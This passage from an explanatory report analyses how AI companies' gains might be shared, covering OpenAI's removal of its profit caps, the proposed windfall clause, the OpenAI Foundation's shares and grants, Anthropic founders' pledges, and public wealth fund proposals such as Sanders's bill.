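| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $1.08 trillion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $9.73 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With C at $1 trillion, the stake is clearly better for the charity if OpenAI ends up worth $1 trillion, but worse by $6.4 trillion if it ends up worth $10 trillion.

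V in this sum is the company's final value, not its valuation today. Investors might value OpenAI at $1 trillion because they think it is equally likely to end up worth $2 trillion or nothing. The cap would then be worth $500 billion to the charity on average (half of the difference between $2 trillion and $1 trillion), and the stake $260 billion, even though the table shows the charity getting nothing from the cap at $1 trillion. However, the charity would be paid last under the cap, whereas it can sell shares long before anybody knows how the company turns out.

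The sum also assumes that V is the same under both arrangements. OpenAI argued that the old structure kept investors away, and if so, the company would have been worth less with the caps. How much less would it have to be worth for the charity to gain from dropping them? With C at $1 trillion, a 26% stake in a $10 trillion company is worth as much as the capped claim on a $3.6 trillion company. The caps would have had to destroy nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's value. For a company worth $2 trillion without caps, a loss of about a quarter would be enough. (The formula leaves out smaller items too, such as the dilution of the 26%, the Foundation's right to extra shares and its old claim of about 2% alongside the investors.)

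The biggest unknown is C. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported in 2024 that valuation experts could not tell whether the charity was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law specialist at UCLA, inferred from a tax filing that the charity was probably entitled to at most half of future profits. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's "all but a fraction", and with thezvi's view that most future profits belonged to the charity. thezvi puts the charity's loss at more than $250 billion and possibly over $500 billion. On Levine's figure, the formula gives $98 billion at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, and $468 billion at $1 trillion. The larger estimates are reasonable for someone who expects OpenAI to keep growing, but nobody outside the company can check them while the caps are secret.

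### Why OpenAI dropped the caps

Altman explained the decision in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published that May. He wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not with many strong AGI companies. He also expected OpenAI to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to serve everyone who wanted to use its products. According to Fortune (2025), he told reporters that an ordinary structure would be easier to understand and would help with acquisitions.

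Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that OpenAI would be transferring "potentially extraordinary future wealth and power" from the public to its investors, although the campaign cared more about keeping the mission ahead of profit. Obsolete challenged Altman's reasoning. The caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well. If competition makes that unlikely, investors lose little by keeping the caps, so their eagerness to remove them suggests that they saw a real chance of reaching them.

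This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer Altman's point. Even a small chance of hitting a cap makes a company less attractive to venture investors than an uncapped competitor. The economist Luigi Zingales, quoted in Obsolete, said that a cap of 100 times did not really constrain OpenAI's fundraising. He is probably right, but this is less obviously true of a cap of seven times.

Competition for new investment does not explain why OpenAI also lifted the profit caps on earlier investors. As thezvi points out, it could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the earlier caps. Court papers suggest one reason is that OpenAI needed the consent of Microsoft, whose profits were capped. Under the 2019 agreement, major decisions needed the consent of partners who had contributed most of the money, and GeekWire found that Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. A Microsoft executive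 testified that its approval rights covered the recapitalization. The new deal removed Microsoft's caps entirely.

After OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft held shares worth about $135 billion. If its cap was $92 billion, one year's increase would have raised it to about $110 billion, so the shares were already worth more than the most Microsoft could have received under the cap at that point. The caps had therefore become relevant before the arrival of AGI.

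### Would a cap make investors more careful?

OpenAI said it capped profits to spread the wealth from AGI and to encourage investors and employees to care about safety as well as money. Weiss doubts that a cap can achieve the second aim.

One objection is that many investors in AI companies don't profit mainly from their shares. Deals that included corporate investors supplied almost 90% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to technology. Even a shareholder with purely financial motives can earn money by selling to the company. Weiss cites reports that OpenAI did or discussed business with companies in which Altman held a stake.

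Microsoft fits this description closely. In July 2019 its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make most of its money from selling it cloud computing, and a profit cap would not have made Microsoft less keen to do so.

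Weiss also objects that a cap changes how much risk an investor will accept, and can lead an investor to oppose safety measures. In one example, a company worth $100 million has two equal owners, each of whom can veto safety decisions. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because it costs money to build. On average the company gains $5 million, so an uncapped owner gains $2.5 million and agrees. An owner with a cap of $50 million gets $50 million if the value rises and $45 million if it falls, an average loss of $2.5 million that only a fairly public-spirited owner would accept. An owner with a cap of $5 million gets $5 million either way, and a cap of $500 million makes no difference.

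The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every gamble, including reckless ones. Suppose the same company considers rushing out a product, with an even chance of ending up worth $130 million or $80 million. The uncapped owner gains $2.5 million on average, while the owner with a $50 million cap loses $5 million and votes against it. Whether a cap helps safety therefore depends on whether the precaution or the release looks like the gamble. At a company racing to release powerful models, the release is more often the gamble.

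Neither objection applies to OpenAI's first reason. A cap far above any ordinary payout can still send trillions of dollars to a charity if the company becomes extraordinarily valuable, even though it doesn't make investors more cautious.

### The windfall clause

A cap limits each investor's return based on what that investor paid, whereas the windfall clause is based on the company's profits as a share of world output. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a short conference paper, introduced the clause, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in a longer report of the same name. OpenAI helped fund the longer report, whose lead author gave an OpenAI email address.

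O'Keefe and colleagues call profits a windfall when they exceed about 1% of world output. They could not find any company that had ever reached that level. Their schedule for sharing these profits works like income tax brackets, and they offer it as an illustration, not a firm proposal.

| Annual profit before tax, as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket that the company gives away |
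|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, is a useful hypothetical signatory because it is already very profitable. In November 2026, Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* put its net income for the latest quarter at $65.3 billion. At that rate, Nvidia would earn $261 billion a year, or 0.22% of world output if world output is roughly $120 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the remaining $141 billion, or $1.4 billion. The true figure would be higher, because the schedule counts profits before tax and the $261 billion is after tax. If tax were a sixth of Nvidia's profits, it would owe about $1.9 billion.

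The payment grows very quickly once profits pass 1% of world output.

| Annual profit before tax | Share of world output | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $261 billion | 0.22% | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion | 18% |

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything, and Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output. Nvidia, with profits of $261 billion a year, would be in the 1% bracket, and its profits would have to more than quadruple to reach the next one.

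The Nvidia example also suggests that the wrong companies might sign. O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind companies that build or use powerful AI systems. If most of the profit goes to the companies that sell them chips and computing power, a clause that binds only the developers will raise very little. In October 2025, Obsolete cited a projection that OpenAI would burn through $115 billion by the end of 2029.

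Profits could also be spread across too many companies to trigger large payments. Ten companies that each earn 0.9% of world output would pay $96 billion in total, while a single company with the same combined profit would pay $1.9 trillion, about 20 times as much. If Altman is right that many companies will build AGI, a schedule designed for one very large company might never collect much, even if total AI profits became immense. A lower threshold, or one based on the combined profits of all signatories, would help.

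### May directors sign it?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that Delaware law allows an ordinary company to promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, even though its directors are supposed to act in its interests and might seem to risk a lawsuit. The state lets companies give to charity, and courts defer to directors who think a gift will benefit the company, for instance through goodwill. The gift must also be reasonable, and courts use the federal limit on tax deductions, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case on this point, the court approved a gift to a museum that the two sides valued at between 7% and 17% of the company's income. No American court had struck down a company's donation in modern times.

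A payment under the clause could far exceed 10% of income, but O'Keefe and colleagues say that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size. The grant was still reasonable because nobody knew then that Facebook would become so valuable.

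To show how little the promise could cost, the report uses the example of a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Using a discount rate of 10% a year, it estimates the cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (The report multiplies by 0.9 for each year. Dividing by 1.1, the more usual method, gives about $1.1 billion.) A large company could justify that cost if the promise helped it to recruit researchers and stay on good terms with governments.

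Signing the clause would be legally easier for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the directors of a public benefit corporation could do so without having to show that it would pay for itself. The report's legal analysis covers ordinary corporations, so it is still relevant to companies such as Nvidia, Google and Microsoft.

### Collecting the money

Once a company has signed, its managers have good reason to make its profits look small. A signatory in the 20% bracket that moved $100 billion of profit to an affiliate outside the agreement would save $20 billion. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group and bind its affiliates. That would stop the simplest tricks, but a company could still lower its profits by selling its services cheaply to a favored partner or by spending the money on its own growth year after year. The clause could instead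 depend on the company's stock market value, which managers can't easily push down without angering shareholders. But then a company might have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

Someone must also be able to sue if the company breaks its commitment. American courts don't usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so under the proposal the company signs a contract with a distributor, the organization that will receive and spend the money. The small payments in the 1% bracket are partly meant to make the commitment easier to enforce, since a company that has paid a few billion dollars a year for a decade will find it hard to argue that it never meant to be bound. They also give the distributor practice at spending the money.

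OpenAI's history suggests that a distributor could give up its claim to windfall profits however well the clause is drafted. OpenAI's charity was in much the same position, with a legal claim to all profits above the caps. The company never had to break its promise because the charity's own directors agreed to exchange the claim for shares. thezvi says that the vote was unanimous. The two attorneys general, who could have gone to court, did not object. A distributor whose directors are close to the signatory could do the same. A fully independent one would be harder to persuade, but it would be negotiating with a company whose profits exceeded the revenue of nearly every government.

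Independence is difficult to combine with the other things O'Keefe and colleagues want from a distributor. The distributor should spend the money effectively, account for its decisions and give everyone in the world some say, perhaps through elections or international organizations. But companies have to be willing to sign, and one way to persuade them is to let them influence the spending. The report leaves open whether the money should go to every country equally, to every person equally or first to the poorest. If everyone alive received an equal share of the $251 billion payment in the table, each would get about $30. The same sum could do far more if it went only to people who had lost their jobs or lived in extreme poverty, but someone would have to choose the recipients.

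Payments under the clause may also come too late. AI could put many people out of work years before any one company earns 1% of world output, and payments are due only after a profitable year. O'Keefe and colleagues did not intend the clause to replace taxes and welfare, and they write that they are "not very confident" that companies should adopt it.

### Signing while the promise looks cheap

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a game-theory model to support the idea that companies might willingly join a windfall clause. In the model, competing developers face pressure to release AI before it is safe. They often benefit from joining, are more willing to join when the competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw even after they learn how capable their competitors are.

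OpenAI did withdraw from its own commitment, six years after making it. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI made its promise alone and its investors, whom the model may not include, wanted the caps removed. Still, this is the only real test so far of whether an AI company keeps such a promise once the profits look likely.

No large AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause, and signing has become more expensive. The 2019 paper recommended having the clause in force before any company had a serious prospect of a windfall. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, about what investors expected Anthropic to be worth at its listing, has a 5% chance of earning $2.4 trillion a year from 2031 onwards. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise would cost its shareholders about $86 billion today, or nearly 6% of the company's value. Directors could no longer defend it as a modest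 gift. The legal argument relies on a low expected cost, so it weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, which is also when the promise becomes worth having.

Companies have been more willing to hand over shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds roughly a twentieth of the company, so shares worth about as much as this hypothetical promise have already been transferred. Shares pay something even if the company is only moderately successful, and the charity that owns them doesn't have to sue to get its money. But at an extreme annual profit of $2.4 trillion, the owner of a twentieth of the company would have a claim to $120 billion before tax, less than half of what the windfall clause would collect.

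## Can a foundation that owns AI shares spend the gains well?

In October 2025 OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps and took shares instead. By the end of the year it was the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. Its 2025 tax filing, which *The New York Times* obtained, put its holdings at about $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned in December.

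The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and held its new shares for only the last nine weeks of the year. Its 2026 grants are a better guide to how it will spend the money.

### What the Foundation owns

The filing lists about $140.2 billion of equity in the company, which was a 26% stake at the time of the restructuring, and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, calls these rights warrants, which entitle their owner to shares later, often only on certain conditions. The Foundation's warrant pays out only if OpenAI's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

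The filing allows a rough guess at the warrant's size. A right to receive shares cannot be worth more than the shares themselves. So if the $26.8 billion is all for this warrant and the valuation is sound, the warrant must cover at least $26.8 billion of shares at year-end prices, about a fifth as many as the Foundation already held. At ten times the October 2025 price, that many shares would be worth about $250 billion.

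### Turning shares into money

The Foundation needs cash to pay grants, however much its shares are worth. OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends soon. It lost $8 billion in 2025, excluding restructuring charges and other non-cash items, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO*. To spend on a large scale, the Foundation will have to sell shares, borrow against them or get cash from the company. It could sell privately, as OpenAI's employees have done, but big sales will be easier after a stock market listing, which may come in 2027. Even then, large holders often have to wait. Many Anthropic employees, for example, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring after its listing, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

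In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to "AI resilience", its name for technical work that makes AI safer and helps society withstand its risks. It gave no time frame. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, $25 billion was about 13% of the Foundation's stake, so it could sell enough shares to cover the whole commitment and remain a very large shareholder.

If the foundation sold everything but its Class N stock, it would lose some influence. It could still appoint the company's directors, but the other shareholders could more easily remove a few of them by a two-thirds vote, and would not need Microsoft's votes to do so.

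The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so it is exempt from two rules for American private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. Private foundations must spend about 5% of the value of their investments each year, which would be more than $8 billion for a foundation with $167 billion. They also generally cannot own more than 20% of a company's voting shares, counting those held by their insiders.

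OpenAI's nonprofit may need to attend to its status as a public charity. A charity usually counts as public because many donors or the government provide much of its support, but OpenAI's nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). If it didn't qualify on this or any other ground, it would have to pay out far more and might have to sell shares.

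A 5% rule might not lead to better grants. Coefficient Giving, a large professional funder of global health and AI safety, has directed just over $8 billion since 2014, about as much as the rule would require the OpenAI Foundation to spend every year. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Even GiveDirectly, which just sends cash to poor households by phone, has had to build a supply chain for $15 handsets in case donations surge.

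### The grants of 2026

By early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, IT之家 reported. It had pledged to grant at least $1 billion in the year from March. The $1 billion is only 0.6% of its assets, but more than 100 times the $7.6 million it granted in 2024. The grants also revive a charity whose annual expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm.

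Much of the early money is for medicine. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists Alzheimer's research, public health datasets and diseases that kill many people among the priorities. Jacob Trefethen, formerly of Coefficient Giving, runs the health program. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI resilience program, which covers model safety, protection for young users and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats.

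In May the Foundation added $250 million for research on AI's effect on jobs, help for people who may soon lose theirs, and new ways to share the economic gains, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. Split among a million people who had lost their jobs, it would come to $250 each, so it can pay for testing ideas but not for replacing incomes on that scale. The Foundation said that "the window to get this right is shorter than we're used to", which is an argument for spending faster than 0.6% a year.

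Nobody can judge the results yet, because most of these grants are only months old. The choice of experienced staff for medical research is encouraging, but choosing an OpenAI founder to fund work on AI's dangers is harder to defend.

### When caution costs the charity money

A halt that lowers OpenAI's share price also shrinks the Foundation's endowment. The Safety and Security Committee is supposed to ignore that loss, but its members know that the Foundation's plans for curing diseases depend on the share price. Taylor presented this link as an advantage because the more the company succeeds, the more money the charity will have.

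The warrant makes the problem worse. Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant rewards speed where the public may need caution, and could bias decisions about releasing models. If the shares reach 9.9 times their October 2025 price, the Foundation's ordinary stake will be worth $1.29 trillion, ignoring dilution, and the warrant will pay nothing. At ten times that price, the stake will be worth $1.3 trillion and the warrant will add perhaps $250 billion. This threshold should have little effect for most of the warrant's 15 years, because a single halt will rarely decide whether the company grows tenfold. But close to the deadline, a delay of a few months could cost the charity the warrant's entire payout.

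The best answer is that the Foundation can sell its other shares and keep control through its Class N stock. Bracy and Aguilar raised this as a warning to investors, but it should reassure the public, because a Foundation with its money elsewhere could halt a product without hurting its own grants. A charity also generally pays no tax on the gain from such a sale, so it can diversify more cheaply than a founder can.

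But the warrant would still tie the Foundation to OpenAI's share price unless the Foundation could sell the warrant too, and its terms are not public. Selling early would also give up future growth, which was the reason for taking a stake. Keeping the shares has one advantage for a charity that wants to help displaced workers, because they will probably be worth most if AI takes over much of human work. They would be worth least after an accident that ruined OpenAI, when the victims might need help. A reasonable compromise would be to sell enough shares, as soon as the market allows, to cover the $25 billion commitment. Most of the conflict would remain, but a later halt could not endanger grants the Foundation had already promised.

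The conflict also affects which projects get money. *Not For Private Gain* warns that the Foundation could avoid safety research that exposes faults in OpenAI's models, and prefer job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. One program offers some evidence against this. In October 2026 the Foundation gave $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 local nonprofits, which may use any company's AI or none (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Corps, which places paid fellows in nonprofits, looks more like what the critics fear, because the host organizations get free credits to use Claude along with a $10,000 grant (Fortune, 2026). Neither example shows whether the OpenAI Foundation would pay for research that embarrassed OpenAI.

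### The Anthropic founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity in the company to charity. At the price of the November 2026 listing, that equity was worth $112 billion. According to Inshorts' *Anthropic's billionaire founders pledge to donate 80% of wealth*, Forbes estimated in December 2025 that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion. On that estimate, the pledge would have been worth about $21 billion.

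The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, and two attorneys general can sue if it misuses them. The founders still own theirs, so each can choose which causes to support and when to give, and no attorney general can protect the shares for charity until a founder donates them. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects AI donors to give faster than earlier donors did, because they believe AI brings extreme danger and great promise.

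The founders' control of Anthropic may give them a reason to delay their giving. The Straits Times reported that a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in the company that holds the founders' 50.1% of the vote. If gifts count as sales, a founder who kept the pledge quickly might lose some power over Anthropic. Founders could also put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charity accounts that let the donor recommend grants later. The donor gets the tax benefit at once, but American law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

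The pledges weaken the founders' personal interest in profit. If a halt cut Anthropic's value by 5%, their combined holding of about $140 billion would lose $7 billion, of which $5.6 billion would have gone to charity. But a founder who cares about those causes has the same conflict as OpenAI's Foundation.

Nonprofits that work on AI safety hope for money from Anthropic's founders and employees, and some may also become slower to criticize the company. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, said that effective altruists, who try to give where it does the most good, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their largest funders, went to prison for fraud. Even if a charity has 50 donors from Anthropic, all their money depends on the same share price.

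According to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic said that its Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares, might also make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as people whose jobs AI has affected. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* reports that the fund may not pay for lobbying or political donations, and that the board may add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50% above an undisclosed baseline. These additions also reward growth, but in smaller steps than OpenAI's warrant, so less money depends on any one threshold.

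### Private judgments about the public good

Even if all this money went to excellent projects, people could object on democratic grounds to who chose them. The OpenAI Foundation exists to benefit all humanity, but the public did not elect its 11 directors, cannot replace them and had no vote on how to divide the money. All 163 nonprofits in the October program are in the United States, though the foundation also has projects abroad, including AI forecasts for small farmers. In 2025 an advisory commission that included the labor leader Dolores Huerta recommended that OpenAI consult communities extensively about its grants, but this advice was not binding.

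The objection applies at least as strongly to Anthropic's founders, who answer to nobody for their choice of causes. In the letter announcing the pledges, Dario Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Founders who give away 80% of their fortune have less to spend on themselves, but they keep the power to decide which problems society works on. The public also bears part of the cost, because donors who give shares avoid the tax they would owe on selling them.

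Defenders of private giving can reply that governments neglect people who cannot vote for them, such as poor people in other countries and future generations. The philosopher Peter Singer called the AI fortunes a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Private funders can also move quickly and support unpopular experiments, such as a new way to share AI's profits, before any legislature is ready to try them. Donors who disagree with one another will also make different mistakes, though this argument applies better to Anthropic's many donors than to the OpenAI Foundation, where one board controls $167 billion.

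The reply is strong for research and trials, but much weaker if grants become the main help for people who lose their jobs to AI. A foundation can end a program when its directors change their minds or its shares fall in value, and the people who relied on it cannot vote the directors out. How OpenAI builds and releases its models also probably affects far more people than the Foundation's first billion dollars of grants. The company spent $34 billion in 2025, including $19 billion on research and development. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told the Associated Press that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as how the charity uses its wealth.

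## Should the public own part of the AI companies?

Unelected charity directors and founders decide how to spend the AI fortunes. With a public wealth fund, a government would decide instead. It would hold shares in AI companies and either pay the returns to citizens or spend them on citizens' behalf. Three American proposals along these lines appeared between April and July 2026. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans said AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a government-run fund, according to Schena (2026).

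### Three proposals and what became of them

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presented the first in April. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes its call for a "Public Wealth Fund" that gives every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. The Decoder reported that the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy. OpenAI admitted that the gains might otherwise concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". But it left policymakers and companies to decide later who would pay into the fund, so the paper doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

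U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more drastic plan on June 18. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require a company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts to issue new shares until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The bill covers makers of AI chips, data centers and advanced robots as well as developers of large models. A company like Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest of the company.

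The third proposal came from Sam Altman. In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares, and that Altman wanted every leading American developer to do the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* notes that the talks were at an early stage, that a deal might need an act of Congress, and that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would join.

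| | OpenAI's paper (April) | Sanders's bill (June) | Altman's reported offer (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | Not specified | 50% | 5% |
| Votes | Not specified | Full votes and board seats | Not reported |
| Who pays | Left to later talks | Existing shareholders, through dilution | Shareholders of the companies that join |
| Who receives | Every citizen | Americans, through direct payments and public services | The public, through a fund like Alaska's |
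| December 2026 | Still a discussion paper | Not passed, and about to lapse | No agreement announced |

OpenAI's paper drew more than 400 responses and led to a program of small research grants. Sanders's bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later action and no other sponsor. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders could introduce it again in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but in early December he was focusing on a broader appeal. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* describes a Senate speech in which he demanded immediate action on AI safeguards.

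The Trump administration liked the idea of public stakes but could not agree on a form. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign fund. Quartz reported that Anthropic was not in talks about giving the government equity. In September the leading companies signed an accord with Trump, but AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes voluntary controls and audits, with no transfer of shares.

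Elon Musk has come closest to acting on the idea. In October he promised every American child one SpaceX share, worth $146, for a total of about $10.7 billion, according to Mint's *Trump thanks ‘legendary’ friend Elon Musk for pledging SpaceX shares*. SpaceX owns xAI, so the children would own a very small part of an AI developer. The Treasury accepts gifts of listed shares for the children's accounts, so Anthropic's shareholders could already do something similar, while OpenAI's would have to wait until the company is listed.

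### What would each American get?

At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion. Split among roughly 340 million Americans, that would be a one-time payment of $125 each. If a fund instead kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value every year, each person would get $5 a year. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that investors bought in at the higher valuation in November, which would raise the one-time payment to $184 and the yearly one to about $7.

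The Sanders plan promises far more. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 per person, but the assumptions behind it are less certain.

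The first question is which companies count. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would be worth about $1.4 trillion at their late 2026 valuations, a fifth of the fund. The rest would have to come from companies such as Nvidia and from the AI businesses that Google, Microsoft and others would have to split off. Nobody knows what those businesses would be worth on their own. If Altman's 5% applied to the same companies, it would raise $700 billion, and a 4% payout would give each American about $82 a year.

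It is also unclear where $350 billion a year in cash would come from. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares. If it sold none, the cash would have to come from dividends, and the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total because other shareholders would own the other half. That is more than two and a half times what Nvidia was earning in late 2026, and OpenAI loses billions of dollars a year. The commission in charge of the fund could sell some shares, but sales on that scale would push prices down and gradually reduce the fund's votes.

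Sanders's office calls the levy a "one-time" tax, but the text also applies it to every later issue of shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the levy, with the fund and private owners holding $50 billion each. It then raises $10 billion from new investors. It must give the fund as many new shares as it sells, so the fund ends up with half of a $110 billion company. The fund has gained $5 billion without paying anything, and the earlier private owners have lost the same amount. The rule also covers shares paid to employees. AI developers raise money constantly and pay researchers largely in shares, so it could discourage investment more than the first levy, which investors would already have absorbed. Lost investment would also shrink the fund. If the prospect of the levy cut the companies' value by 30%, the annual payment would fall to $720.

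The press release adds that the companies, not the federal government, will bear the losses if their value falls. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. A fund that owns half of an industry takes half of its losses, and the payments to citizens would fall with share prices.

Prospect argues that even a large fund would be too small to replace wages, since American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024. The Sanders payment would replace about 3% of that, and a 5% stake in OpenAI would replace almost none of it. But a fund can be worthwhile without replacing wages, since an extra $4,000 a year would matter to a poor family of four.

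### Alaska, Norway and the difference between oil and shares

Supporters of all three proposals point to funds built on oil. The Alaska Permanent Fund, set up 50 years ago, invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays every resident a dividend. The dividend can change sharply from year to year. According to Sanders's bill, it fell by 60% from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, then was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Norway's fund is worth more than $2 trillion, according to *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026).

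The Alaska comparison makes the Sanders dividend look optimistic. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary from Sanders's office puts Alaska's fund at over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 people. The Sanders fund would hold about $20,600 per American and pay the same $1,000 dividend as Alaska's. Alaska's fund holds about six times as much per person, though it could pay a larger dividend if it did not also fund the state government.

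Oil royalties also arrive as cash, whether or not the oil company makes a profit that year. A fund can use the cash to buy thousands of investments, so it no longer depends on oil. Shares in AI companies may pay nothing for years, and a fund that must keep them remains tied to one industry. OpenAI's version, with investments across the economy, is closer to the Norwegian model in this respect.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska used revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). AI shares, by contrast, already belong to somebody. Sanders replies that AI is also built on a public resource: the books, code, art and conversations the models learned from. That is a fair argument for some kind of payment, but it doesn't justify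 50% or explain why only Americans should receive the money, since people all over the world wrote the text.

### Sharing the gains and controlling the decisions

Sanders wants the fund to pay people money and to use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". Many disagreements about public ownership come from treating these two separate purposes as one.

A fund can share gains without any control by holding non-voting shares, as Amazon and Google do at Anthropic. The government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, which works rather like a non-voting stake, although shares can gain value before a company makes a profit. The government can also have some control without a claim on profits. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some of the company's decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

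The example of Tern, the hypothetical developer, shows why the fund's instructions matter more than its size. Tern's shareholders expect $95 million from releasing a model now and $60 million from testing it first, but an early release does $95 million of expected harm to outsiders. Suppose a public fund owns half of Tern. If its managers care only about returns, they will vote for the early release, which brings the fund $47.5 million instead of $30 million. If they also count the harm, they will vote to wait, because an early release costs the public $47.5 million overall. With a 5% stake, either kind of manager would vote the same way as before but have too few votes to decide the outcome.

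Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by Congress. The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. Those directors could put these goals ahead of profit without risking a lawsuit, which is stronger protection than directors of a public benefit corporation have.

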